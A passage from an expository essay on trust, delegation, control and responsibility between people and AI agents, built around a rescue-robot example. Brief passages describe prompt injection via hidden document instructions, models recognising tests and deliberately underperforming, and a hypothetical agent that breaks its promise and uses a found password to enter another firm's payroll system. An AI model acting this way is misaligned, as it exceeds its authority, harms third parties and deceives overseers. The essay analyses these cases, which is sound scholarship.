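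In the three-part model, Holton mostly describes the decision and Hieronymi the evaluation. Ana can decide to send the robot, but she can't decide that its chance of success is 0.7. To raise her estimate honestly, she would have to learn something new or improve the robot's chances.

Hieronymi's reasons for entrusting can also lower the threshold without changing the estimate of success. Suppose Ana is choosing between a new recruit and an experienced searcher, with the same payoffs as for the robot. She gives the recruit a 0.55 chance of completing the survey, so sending him is worth 1.9 points, less than the 3 she gets from the experienced searcher. But she thinks that showing trust in him would be good for the team, and values this at 2 points whether or not he succeeds. The threshold drops from 0.611 to 0.5, so she sends him, although her estimate is still 0.55. If her estimate were 0.5,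 she would need 2 extra points to break even instead of 1.1. This fits Hieronymi's claim that the less you trust someone, the more you must depend on the value of trusting.

The model leaves some disagreements between the two philosophers unresolved. Both say trust requires a risk of betrayal, while Castelfranchi and Falcone require only a risk of failure. Hieronymi adds that if you believe someone only because her statements have proved reliable, you are treating her like a good thermometer. Castelfranchi and Falcone would accept a record of reliability as one source of trust.

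### Acting without trust, and trust without action

The threshold can be very low when a trustor has no good alternative. Suppose all the searchers are busy, and Ana would lose 5 points if the corridor were left unsurveyed, because the evacuees would have to stay where they are. Sending the robot is then worthwhile if 18p − 8 is greater than −5, that is, if p is above 0.167, so she would send the robot even if she expected it to fail four times out of five.

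*The Practical Rationality of Trust* treats forced dependence of this kind as mere reliance if the person would not have chosen it. According to Cofta (2021), research on computational trust has paid too little attention to situations with little or no choice. He cites researchers who claim that trust always requires a choice, and Niklas Luhmann's view that a person with no other options can still choose between trusting and distrusting. In the three-part model, Ana has made a real decision on the basis of a poor evaluation because she lacked other options.

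A person under orders can also delegate a task to a machine without intending to rely on it. Suppose Ana's commander tells her to send a robot that she gives a 0.3 chance of success. She sends it because disobeying would be worse, but she keeps the evacuees away from the corridor and gets a searcher ready to repeat the survey. She does not intend to rely on the robot, since none of her plans needs its film.

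A person can also trust a machine without relying on it. Ana might give a robot a 0.9 chance of succeeding, which makes it worth 8.2 points, and still send a searcher worth 9 instead.

The National Academies committee observed that many studies measure trust by reliance. A researcher who measured Ana's trust this way would record high trust in the robot she expects to fail and low trust in the one she thinks highly of.

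### People who could delegate or do it themselves

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded what people do when they can either delegate a task to an AI agent or do it themselves. They built a program for managing a website, in which users could edit posts and user accounts through ordinary pages or ask a chat assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model, to make the same changes.

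The researchers analysed data from 73 undergraduates, who worked through the same 16 tasks in the same order. The tasks included writing a post, looking up a user and deleting an account. One group of 23 had only the ordinary pages. Another 25 could also use the assistant as they liked. The remaining 25 had the same choice but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

| Group | Seconds per task | Clicks per task | Page changes per task |
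|---|---|---|---|
| Pages only | 48.2 | 9.99 | 2.14 |
| Free choice | 51.9 | 8.05 | 1.91 |
| Told to rely on the assistant | 46.6 | 5.71 | 1.56 |

The groups did not differ statistically significantly in time, but every pair of groups differed significantly in clicks. The students told to rely on the assistant also changed pages significantly less often than either of the other groups, so the assistant saved them effort.

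Dizon and colleagues expected the students to use the assistant less for riskier operations. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for both reading and deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating, but these differences were not significant. The result is weak evidence against a cap on damage, because the students worked in a program built for the experiment and probably had little to lose from a wrong deletion.

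The students differed much more from one another. About half the variation in messages was between individuals, and accounting for their group hardly changed that share. The instruction to rely on the assistant raised its use only modestly, and some students who received it rarely or never used the assistant. Such an instruction gives people a reason to delegate but little reason to think the assistant will do the job well.

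Dizon and colleagues suggest that people may already have a fairly stable tendency to trust machines. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because they did not ask the students about trust. The threshold suggests other explanations. A student who finds the pages easy to use has a better alternative to the assistant, and so needs more trust in it before delegating makes sense. Another may dislike typing requests.

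The number of messages is also a rough measure of delegation. A student who deletes an account with a single message counts as using the assistant less than one who sends three messages to check what it is doing, although the first may trust it more. Dizon and colleagues propose giving people a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust before they use the program, and comparing the answers with the logs. To tell a difference in trust from a difference in thresholds, researchers would also have to ask people how likely they think the assistant is to succeed at each task and how much trouble it would be to do it themselves.

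## Delegation: what is handed over and what is kept

Once Ana intends to rely on the robot, she must also decide how much of the survey to leave to it. She could specify every metre of the route or only the result she wants, and she could watch the camera feed throughout or wait for the finished film. Unlike the decision to rely, these choices come in degrees, so her trust can affect them even when it doesn't change whether she sends the robot.

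Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argued that the field needed a theory of delegation because one common meaning of "agent" is something that carries out a task on somebody's behalf. They also wanted to define a machine's autonomy by the kind and level of delegation it receives. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) informally defined delegation as what happens when one agent needs or likes another's action and includes that action in its own plan.

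A task in their sense is an action paired with its result. If Ana delegates a drive down the corridor, she also delegates some result of the drive, such as a film. If she delegates only the film, she also delegates whatever action will produce it, even if she doesn't know what that action will be.

A trustor can delegate by speaking a request or typing a command, or without doing anything an onlooker could see. The trustor may then depend on a trustee who never learns of it, or the two may be bound by an agreement.

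### Exploiting, inducing and agreeing

Suppose another team's robot drives through Ana's corridor every hour, and anyone on the site can open its camera feed. Ana could wait for the next pass. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. It requires only that Ana trusts the other robot to get the film and decides to rely on it.

The other team doesn't know that Ana is relying on its eleven o'clock pass. Weak delegation can exist entirely in the trustor's mind, so the trustee doesn't need a mind and could be a fixed camera. But the other team also owes Ana nothing, so it has no reason to warn her if it cancels the pass.

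Ana could also get the other robot to do something it would not otherwise have done. If its software sends it towards loud noises, she could have someone bang on a pipe at the far end of the corridor. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this mild delegation, in which the trustor induces the behaviour she needs without asking for it. Inducing a person's behaviour in this way can become manipulation.

In strict delegation, the trustee knows that Ana is relying on it and agrees to do the task. Both sides then believe, and know that the other believes, that Ana wants the film and that the trustee can get it, intends to, and has committed itself to her. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the request and the acceptance as two sides of one relation, which they also call a contract. A searcher who tells Ana "I'll do it" has entered into this relation, and she could fairly complain if he left without telling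 her.

Ana's own robot is harder to classify. It moves because she commands it to, so she isn't exploiting something it would have done anyway. It sends back a message accepting the job, but philosophers dispute whether a machine can commit itself. If it can't, commanding a simple robot is probably closer to mild delegation than to strict delegation, even though the messages look like an agreement.

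Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, object that Castelfranchi and Falcone leave the communicative side of delegation implicit. In their account, a person who delegates by request relies on someone else's action, and intends to tell him both that she is relying on him and that he now has permission to act. She must have the authority to give that permission, and he must not have had permission before. Their example is a car owner who asks a mechanic to repair his car. Delegation by order is a stronger form that creates an obligation instead of a permission, as when a company president sends an employee to a meeting with journalists.

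The requirement that the other person lacked permission suits a mechanic, who may not open up a stranger's car, but it excludes ordinary cases. If a searcher was already free to enter the corridor, Ana would be making a request, not delegating, when she asked him to survey it. The definition also excludes weak and mild delegation. Unlike Castelfranchi and Falcone's plan-based definition, however, it accounts for a trustee who is able and willing to do a task but has no right to do it.

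### How much of the method to prescribe

Ana could tell the robot to drive twelve metres along the left-hand wall, stop at each door and film the ceiling there for five seconds. This is closed delegation, since the robot only has to execute the steps. In open delegation, she could instead ask it to find out whether the ceiling is safe to walk under, and leave the route, stops and camera angles to the robot. Most real instructions fall somewhere between the two.

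Delegation can also leave open whether to act at all. If Ana says "film it again if necessary", the robot has to decide what counts as necessary.

A trustor may prefer open delegation because she is busy or lacks the skill to plan the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress another reason, that she often can't see what the trustee will see. Suppose the robot has a 0.95 chance of following a passable route successfully. Ana hasn't been in the corridor and thinks a route she drew up would have a 0.7 chance of being passable. Closed delegation then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. If the robot, with its sensors, has a 0.85 chance of choosing a passable route, open delegation succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

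Another robot might have the same tracks but a route planner that finds a passable route only 60 percent of the time. Under open delegation its chance of success is 0.57, which is below the 0.611 that Ana's payoffs require. Under closed delegation the chance is still 0.665. (All these figures are invented.) She should therefore send this robot only with a fixed route.

According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, open delegation requires trust in the trustee's ability to find a plan, choose between plans, stick to one, judge what resources it needs and check its own work. They expect a trustor who doubts one of these abilities to take back that part of the job and leave the rest to the trustee. So Ana can't use a single degree of trust to decide how to delegate, even if she can use it to decide whether to.

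Because Ana left the method open, she doesn't know which route the robot has chosen. She also delegated only part of the plan, so the robot has no information about the evacuees waiting for its film. When a trustor delegates in this way, there can be no single agent who knows the whole plan, even though at least one agent knows each part.

### Levels of help

The trustee also decides how much of the trustor's purpose to take on. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify the possibilities by comparing what the trustee does with what the trustor delegated. In the examples below, Ana has asked the robot to enter by the east door and film the corridor ceiling.

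| Level | What the trustee does | Ana's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | achieves only part of the result | films half the ceiling and comes back |
| Literal help | does exactly what the trustor delegated | enters by the east door and films the ceiling |
| Overhelp | does more, within the trustor's plan | also films the lobby that people would have to cross next |
| Critical help | gets the result in another way | finds the east door blocked and enters by the west door |
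| Critical overhelp | does more, and in another way | enters by the west door and also films the lobby |
| Hyper-critical help | serves an interest the trustor had overlooked, instead of the task | detects gas near the stairwell and leaves the survey to measure it |

The levels above literal help are useful because trustors make mistakes. Ana may have asked for something impossible, or for something that would harm another of her goals. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a real collaborator, unlike a tool, must be able to oppose an instruction for the trustor's own sake. But they concede that an agent clever enough to do this is also slower to obey and more likely to produce something the trustor did not expect.

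Conflicts can therefore arise even when the trustee is trying to help. If the robot enters by the west door, it may delay a crew propping the ceiling there. If it films the lobby, it may repeat another robot's work. In both cases the robot has changed its part of the plan without considering the rest. The robot and Ana may also disagree about what an action achieves, for instance if the robot films the ceiling from the doorway and the engineer can't make out the cracks.

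Conflict can also arise over who has the authority to make a choice. Ana may agree that the west door was the better choice and still object that the robot had no right to choose it, because another commander controls that side of the building. Falcone and Castelfranchi say a trustee is entitled to take an action when both sides know that the trustor has committed herself not to oppose it or be surprised by it. Ana could avoid many of these disputes by telling her team beforehand which doors the robot may choose.

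Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately leave out agents that pursue their own goals. This is a large omission, because Ana may be unable to tell such an agent from one that is helping her. On her map, a robot that leaves its survey to measure gas looks much like one that is lost or serving somebody else's purpose. The more freedom she gives the robot to depart from her instructions for her benefit, the more she needs a way to find out why it did so.

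Helping too little may be the more common fault in current systems. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that current AI models comply with any request that does not trigger a safety filter, and may be less likely to challenge requests because training has made them sycophantic. In the table's terms, such a model gives literal help when critical help would be better. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask about a request that is technically safe but ambiguous in context.

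### Task, authority, responsibility and accountability

Suppose the robot pushes open a fire door to get into the corridor. It completes the survey, but smoke spreads through the open door into the stairwell and two searchers need treatment. To sort out what happened, Ana has to distinguish four things she might have given the robot.

The robot did its task, which was to film the ceiling. Authority is the right to do what the task requires, which may have included opening fire doors. Responsibility is the duty to see that the job goes properly, which includes noticing the smoke. Accountability means answering for the outcome afterwards by explaining it, accepting blame or paying for the damage. A person can have either responsibility or accountability without the other, although writers often use the two words interchangeably. For example, a searcher may be responsible for keeping the door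 shut, while Ana, his commander, has to account for it to an inquiry.

A machine can receive a task and also authority, at least in the sense of permissions that other systems enforce. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, work out how software could grant such authority to AI agents. They reject the idea that an agent should simply inherit all its user's permissions, although their scheme can express such full delegation. A narrower delegation may cover only certain resources, expire after a set time, hold only under stated conditions, or require several people's approval. Ana's robot might have permission to open doors on the ground floor for the next twenty minutes, provided the building engineer has also agreed.

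In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, an agent may open a folder only if, when it requests access, it has a delegation from someone who may open the folder, either directly or through others, and is working in a session that covers the folder. It loses permission if the delegation or the session ends. Ibrahim and Li proved that their rules preserve existing human permissions and tested how fast the checks run on large artificial data sets, but this work doesn't show whether people would write sensible permissions.

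An agent that is very good at its task can still be easy to fool, so giving it authority carries a risk. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent into misusing its valid permissions, for example through instructions hidden in a document. Ana might therefore trust an agent to do the work but give it only the authority the work requires.

Responsibility is harder to transfer. Timothy Norman and Chris Reed, in *Delegation and Responsibility* (2000), start from imperatives. Longin and Nguyen summarise their view as saying that issuing an imperative creates an obligation for the other agent, and find this too simple as an account of delegation. But Norman and Reed also distinguish between merely satisfying an imperative and doing so wholeheartedly. Suppose Ana orders a survey, the robot never leaves its case, and a passing engineer happens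 to film the ceiling. Ana's order is satisfied in one sense, because she has her film, but not wholeheartedly, because the robot did nothing to bring it about.

A machine can do much of what wholehearted satisfaction involves. A robot could track its own progress, try another route when it gets stuck and report that the film is too dark to use. Ana can reasonably hand over this sort of work and call it responsibility. Whether the robot has a duty to do the work, or only a program that does it, depends on whether machines can have commitments, which is disputed.

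Handing over responsibility doesn't normally free the person who had it. Ibrahim and Li take their model of delegation from contract law, in which a delegator passes a duty to a delegate, and a third party, the obligee, is entitled to its performance. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the delegator still owes the duty unless the obligee agrees to release her. If Ana has promised the evacuees a safe way out, she still owes them one after giving the survey to a robot. Ibrahim and Li's software, however, passes on permission to act, which is much less than a duty.

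### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine has done. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could have predicted and controlled it. The operator of an ordinary machine can do both when she uses it as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. But a machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the programmer nor the operator can predict what it will do, and the machine itself cannot sensibly be blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

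If Ana's robot has fixed software that opens any unlocked door, there is no responsibility gap. Someone chose that rule, and Ana could have looked it up. Matthias's argument applies if the robot learned to push at doors over its last twenty surveys without anyone knowing.

Sven Nyholm replied in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that this picture exaggerates how far such machines act on their own. He accepts that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but people start them, set their goals, supervise them and can take them out of service. He therefore regards the machines' actions as part of a collaboration that people manage, and we often hold managers responsible for work whose details they could not foresee. Ana didn't know that the robot would open the fire door, but she knew that she was sending a machine that learns into a burning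 building without having told it to leave the fire doors alone.

Nyholm's reply works well for carelessness, but it does not cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something no one could have expected. A law that makes the owner pay regardless of fault would settle who compensates the injured searchers, but not whether anyone is to blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish between blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm, and treat each as something that can be absent.

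The reply also assumes that the managers have real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person without meaningful control over a system absorbs the liability when it fails. If Ana had to approve the route choices of thirty robots, one every few seconds, she would be formally responsible for every decision while making hardly any of them herself. Whoever keeps the accountability therefore also needs enough time and information to exercise control.

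### Matching delegation to the task

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a framework for delegation between people and AI agents in any combination. They define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets roles and limits, makes the intent clear and establishes trust. Splitting a job into parts and sending them out is not enough. The framework draws on research about human organisations, and they report no experiments with it.

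The framework describes tasks by eleven characteristics, such as cost, duration and how subjective success is. For Ana, the most useful are how bad a failure would be, whether anyone can undo it, and how easily someone can verify the result. Filming a ceiling does little harm if it goes wrong, and an engineer can quickly tell whether the film is usable. Opening a fire door may be impossible to undo. Under the framework, the robot would have standing permission to film but would have to ask each time before opening a door.

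For tasks that are hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing the work until someone can check each piece. Ana couldn't easily check an answer to "Is the corridor safe?", but she could check twenty photographs, one for each ceiling panel, and leave the judgement of safety to the engineer. However, a person can check every piece and still miss a danger in how they combine, for example if twenty sound panels hang from one cracked beam.

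Accountability is the least convincing part of the transfer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent could deposit money before starting a task and lose it after a failure, and that an agent with a poor record would lose future work. They also suggest that where work passes through several agents, one of them might have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person in charge for new authority. These rules could give an agent's owner strong reasons to be careful. But the money belongs to a company or a person, who bears the loss, and an agent can accept liability only because somebody with assets or insurance can pay.

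Their use of the word "trust" also shows why the social model's distinctions are useful. They first define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the other agent can do the task as intended, but a few lines later they define it as a private threshold the delegator sets. In Ana's case, the belief was 0.616 and the threshold 0.611. If she confused the two, she couldn't tell whether to improve the robot or lower the stakes.

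Tomašev and colleagues accept that careful delegation would take more effort than it saves when a task is short and predictable and little is at stake. For example, Ana doesn't need a contract and an audit to have the robot switch on its lamp.

### Who checks the work

In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies of people working with artificial agents, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) say that humans must keep the final decision in fields such as healthcare and aviation. But a final decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the work is going. Falcone and Castelfranchi define control as finding out whether an action has succeeded. They treat it as a further action that somebody has to perform, and list four ways to assign it.

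Ana can keep the control and watch the film herself. She can give it to a third party, such as the engineer. She can leave it to the robot, which compares its own pictures with a floor plan and reports any gaps. Or she can give it up, so that nobody checks. People often make this choice without saying so, because a job title or a past arrangement already implies who checks. The robot becomes more autonomous as Ana prescribes less of the method, leaves it more decisions, and gives up or hands over more of the control.

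Whoever has control can check only the outcome or follow the process, a distinction drawn by Tomašev and colleagues. Following the process takes more effort but suits long or critical tasks. The checker may ask the agent for reports, look for traces of its work, such as new entries on a shared map, or inspect its reasoning if the maker allows it. Tomašev and colleagues caution that the reasoning a language model writes down doesn't always match what is going on inside it.

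Falcone and Castelfranchi found in *Issues of Trust and Control on Agent Autonomy* (2002) that checking reflects a lack of trust only in a narrow sense. Checking competes with trust in the trustee, since Ana would have less reason to watch a robot she was sure of. But to go ahead, she needs confidence that she will get the film, and checks can supply some of that confidence.

Take the robot with an even chance of finishing the survey, which was worth only 1 point to Ana against the searcher's 3. She could have a crew member watch the feed and take over the steering when the robot gets into trouble. Suppose he notices 90 percent of the failures in time and can rescue the survey in two thirds of those cases. The chance of success rises to

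0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.8

and sending the robot is worth 6.4 points. Even if the crew member's time costs 2 points, that leaves 4.4, so she should send the robot. Her trust in the robot itself is still only 0.5.

As with the recovery cable, Ana has to trust the crew member too. If he is so tired that he would notice only 30 percent of the failures, the chance of success is 0.6. Sending the robot is then worth 0.8 points after she subtracts his time, so she should send the searcher.

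The crew member is a safeguard who limits the damage once the robot has gone wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish this from control that influences the trustee to make fewer mistakes. A recruit who knows that Ana will inspect his film may hold the camera more carefully. Or he may conclude that she doesn't trust him, stop using his judgement and film only what she is likely to inspect. Control can therefore make the recruit more or less reliable, and Ana should adjust her trust in him accordingly.

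Being watched doesn't change how a simple robot behaves, although sending a constant video stream could drain its battery and make it less likely to finish its task. More capable systems may behave differently when they are observed. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models recognised that they were being tested, or deliberately performed below their ability. If a machine changes its behaviour when it detects a check, its record under supervision is a poor guide to how it will behave unsupervised.

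People who receive constant requests for approval can also tire and start to approve without looking, so Tomašev and colleagues propose making them stop and think only when the stakes or the uncertainty is high. They point out that someone who leaves all the routine work to machines gradually loses practice and may no longer be able to judge the difficult cases that remain hers. If Ana never surveys a corridor herself, she will eventually find it hard to tell a good film from a bad one.

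### What people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI system to do, assuming it could do the task completely. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, including household management and personal finance. Between April and July 2026, each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

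In 15.0 percent of the ratings, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16.0 percent they wanted it to do none of it. The remaining ratings were "a little" (17.7 percent), "a moderate amount" (25.6 percent) and "a lot" (25.8 percent). Asking only whether people would delegate would have hidden most of this variation.

On a scale of desired automation from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, and 31.8 percent of ratings there were for no automation. Personal finance averaged 2.07, but people were divided, with 17.0 percent wanting to hand over everything and 18.7 percent nothing.

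People also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would trust different parties with the task. AI agents averaged 3.02, human workers 3.41, and teams of a human and an AI 3.43. Wheeler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers. When someone's trust in the AI was one point higher, the amount they wanted to automate was 0.47 points higher on average, with the other factors in the model held constant. This fits Falcone and Castelfranchi's claim that trust affects how much a trustor delegates, but doesn't prove it. Both ratings came from the same person in the same questionnaire, and someone who likes the idea of automating a task may report more trust for that reason.

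People wanted to automate more of a task if they had already used AI for it or expected to save money, and less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. In the social model, this worry concerns the dependence belief, because a person who enjoys planning a trip is no better off having a machine do it, however well the machine plans. Concern about privacy had no detectable effect once the other factors were controlled for.

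Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. They base this on written answers from people who wanted at least some automation. One respondent would let an agent find an appointment time but wanted to approve it before the agent confirmed. In the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify, 66.2 percent of respondents asked the AI to help or work alongside them, 48.0 percent asked it to carry out the task, and 25.6 percent asked for both.

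Only 8.8 percent explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. This is weak evidence that people generally want to retain authority, although some may have taken that right for granted. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with the technology. About 88 percent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, and more than half used language models every day. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people who have had an agent spend their money or cancel the wrong appointment may want to approve much more.

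## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Several philosophers argue that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. They would object that the Americans surveyed by Wheeler and colleagues could not sensibly rate how far they would trust AI agents. If these philosophers are right, Ana doesn't trust her robot, however good its record, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of machines describes something other than trust.

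### The argument from betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). To trust someone, in her view, is to rely on their goodwill towards you. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier remarks, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits.

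Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014). She held that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. In one of her examples, a person regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague regularly eats the leftovers. On a day when the first person eats everything, the colleague goes hungry but has no grounds for feeling betrayed, since nobody had made a commitment to feed him.

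Applied to machines, these ideas yield a short argument:

1. Someone you trust can betray you, whereas something you merely rely on can only disappoint you.
2. Nothing can betray you unless it is capable of goodwill towards you or has a commitment to you.
3. Machines are incapable of goodwill and have no commitments.
4. People can therefore rely on machines but cannot trust them.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to establish a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan distinguishes rational, affective and normative accounts of trust. AI meets every requirement of the rational account, but he thinks that account describes only reliance. The other two require a trustee that has emotions or that people can hold responsible, and he argues that AI fails both requirements.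 *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise argues that medical systems, such as those that detect eye disease in images, can be reliable but not trustworthy.

### How well the premises hold up

The argument concerns when a sense of betrayal is justified, so it is compatible with the fact that people talk of trusting a rope and swear at printers. A printer gives nobody a good reason to feel betrayed. The distinction also has practical consequences. If a human searcher abandons the corridor without telling Ana, she will want an explanation, and a sincere apology may restore some of her confidence in him, whereas she will want the log file and a technician if the robot does the same.

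However, the possibility of betrayal mostly concerns a trustee's disposition, and people also trust each other's competence. A searcher who examines the ceiling carefully but misjudges a crack has not betrayed Ana, although she trusted his judgment. Castelfranchi and Falcone, who use "trust" for both disposition and competence, can agree that betrayal is a special kind of harm and still deny that all trust involves a risk of it.

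Goodwill is a poor condition for trust. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting him. Ana can also trust a searcher who dislikes her if he takes his job seriously. Commitment is a better condition because it fits both cases, since the searcher undertook to search and the victim never undertook to give his money away. It also explains why Ana doesn't distrust a passing postman even though she doesn't rely on him to survey the corridor, as he never took on that job. The argument against trust in machines should therefore probably rest on commitment rather than goodwill.

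So the important claim is that machines have no commitments. This is obviously true of a thermostat. The robot is a slightly harder case, because Hawley counts commitments that people never chose, including some that come with a role, and the robot has a role in Ana's team. But a searcher's role binds him because others can ask him to answer for neglecting it and he understands what they are asking, which isn't possible with a tracked robot.

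A language model can at least write that it accepts the blame, apologise and propose a remedy. Whether this amounts to taking responsibility is disputed, and no experiment has settled this so far. Sceptics can point out that failing again has no known bad consequences for the model, whereas a person who breaks a promise usually risks a damaged reputation, a lost job or a guilty conscience.

Ryan also warns that calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use AI. But people seem able to call an aircraft trustworthy and still blame the airline for a crash. The warning is a reason to be careful with the word whether or not machines can make commitments, so it does not show that they can't.

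### Accounts of trust that leave betrayal out

In 2000 Castelfranchi and Falcone contrasted risk, which concerns the outcome of a choice, with trust, which "is about somebody". Their 2020 chapter extends trust to instruments and technologies. The two positions are compatible if a "theory of the mind" is one kind of picture of what goes on inside the trustee. For a lift, the picture contains cables and brakes instead of aims. A passenger can still distinguish a fault in the brakes, which concerns internal trust, from a power cut, which concerns external trust.

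A lift cannot be tempted to let its passengers down, but this does not matter to them either, because they had already rejected the game theorists' view that trust requires such a temptation.

Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that trust combines rationality and feeling, so their theory is not simply what Ryan calls the rational account. But this does not answer his objection, because he is asking about the trustee's emotions, and the feeling in their theory is the trustor's.

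Mariarosaria Taddeo went further in *Modelling Trust in Artificial Agents* (2010), with an account of trust between software agents that have no feelings. An agent works out another's trustworthiness from its record of successes and, if the result meets a threshold, delegates the task without supervising it. Taddeo treats trust as a property of the dealings between the two agents, one that reduces the effort they require from the trustor. Baier could accept all of this and call it unsupervised reliance. Explaining why such reliance is useful does not by itself show that it is trust.

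According to Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, the view that artificial agents can only be relied on, not trusted, assumes that their behaviour is completely predictable and that trust requires a human relationship. He argues from uncertainty that they can be trusted. Ana would not need to trust the robot if she knew exactly what it would do, and she could only gamble if she knew nothing about it. Trust belongs between these extremes, where she knows enough to make a reasoned decision but cannot fully control the outcome.

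Durante's point works against anyone who excludes machines merely because they are mechanisms. But uncertainty is not enough to make something a trustee, or Mayer's farmer would be trusting the rain. Durante therefore also uses criteria for being an agent that he takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi:

- Interactivity means that the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy means that it can change its state without this being a direct response to something outside it.
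- Adaptability means that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A basic thermostat only reacts to the temperature, so it is interactive but not autonomous. A lift that returns to the ground floor after standing idle has some autonomy, but its rules never change, and the same is true of a survey robot with fixed software. A language-model agent seems to meet all three criteria, because what it reads early in a job can change how it acts later. But if one looks only at the agent's trained network, which normally stays fixed during the job, the agent is not adaptable. Floridi accepts this sort of result because he thinks the answer depends on the level of detail at which one describes the system.

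None of the three criteria requires goodwill or commitment, so an agent could meet them all and still be incapable of betraying anyone. Durante shows, without refuting Hawley, that relying on such a machine has much in common with trusting a person, especially the need to decide with incomplete information.

He is more useful on when people need trust at all. A music producer who wants a band to perform can sign a contract that compensates her if the band doesn't turn up. If the musicians are in no state to play, she can prevent a bad concert by using a recording. But if she wants to show that they are great live performers, she has to trust them to play well. Ana could similarly hire the robot from a firm that refunds failed surveys, or fence off the rooms it must not enter. She has to leave to the robot whatever she cannot secure in these ways.

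### The people behind the machine

One could also accept that machines cannot betray anyone and hold that we trust the people who make and run them. A lift passenger then relies on the lift but trusts the maintenance firm and the safety inspector. These people have commitments, and they betray the passenger if they sign off a check they never made. Baier and Hawley would readily call this trust.

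AI companies openly invite users to trust their models. In announcing *GPT-6 Astra*, a language model released in September 2026, OpenAI tells users that they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Customers can hold OpenAI to that statement. The company also publishes a Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent.

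A company that says how it wants a model to behave has not guaranteed that the model will behave that way. OpenAI could make an honest effort and still release a model that sometimes fails to do what its user intends. The user would then suffer a failure without anybody having betrayed them, a situation close to the responsibility gap that Matthias described. It would be different if the company had known about the fault and hidden it.

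Trusting a machine's makers also can't replace judging the machine itself. Ana may fully trust the manufacturer to be honest and learn from its manual that the robot is bad at climbing.

### Four machines

Examples of particular machines make the positions easier to compare. Suppose Ana also uses an agent built on a language model. She asks it to list everyone who was in the building, using only the site's records, and it writes that it will use nothing else. It then finds a password in an old email and logs in to the payroll system of a firm on the second floor.

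| | Goodwill or commitment | What Ana could trust it to do, on the social model | People she could trust instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | none | carry her to the right floor | the owner, the maintenance firm and the inspector |
| Thermostat | none | keep the room at 20 degrees | the manufacturer |
| Survey robot that reports its own limits | none, on most views | film the corridor or report that it can't | the manufacturer and the technician who set the limits |
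| Language-model agent | disputed | compile the list, but not keep to the site's records | the developer and whoever connected it to the network |

The two sides agree on all the facts about the lift and the thermostat, and disagree only about whether to call a person's reliance on them "trust". The argument from betrayal treats the two machines alike, but a passenger risks her life on the lift and only some comfort on the thermostat. Castelfranchi and Falcone can say that the lift therefore needs far more of her trust, and a defender of mere reliance can say that she should demand far more reliability from it.

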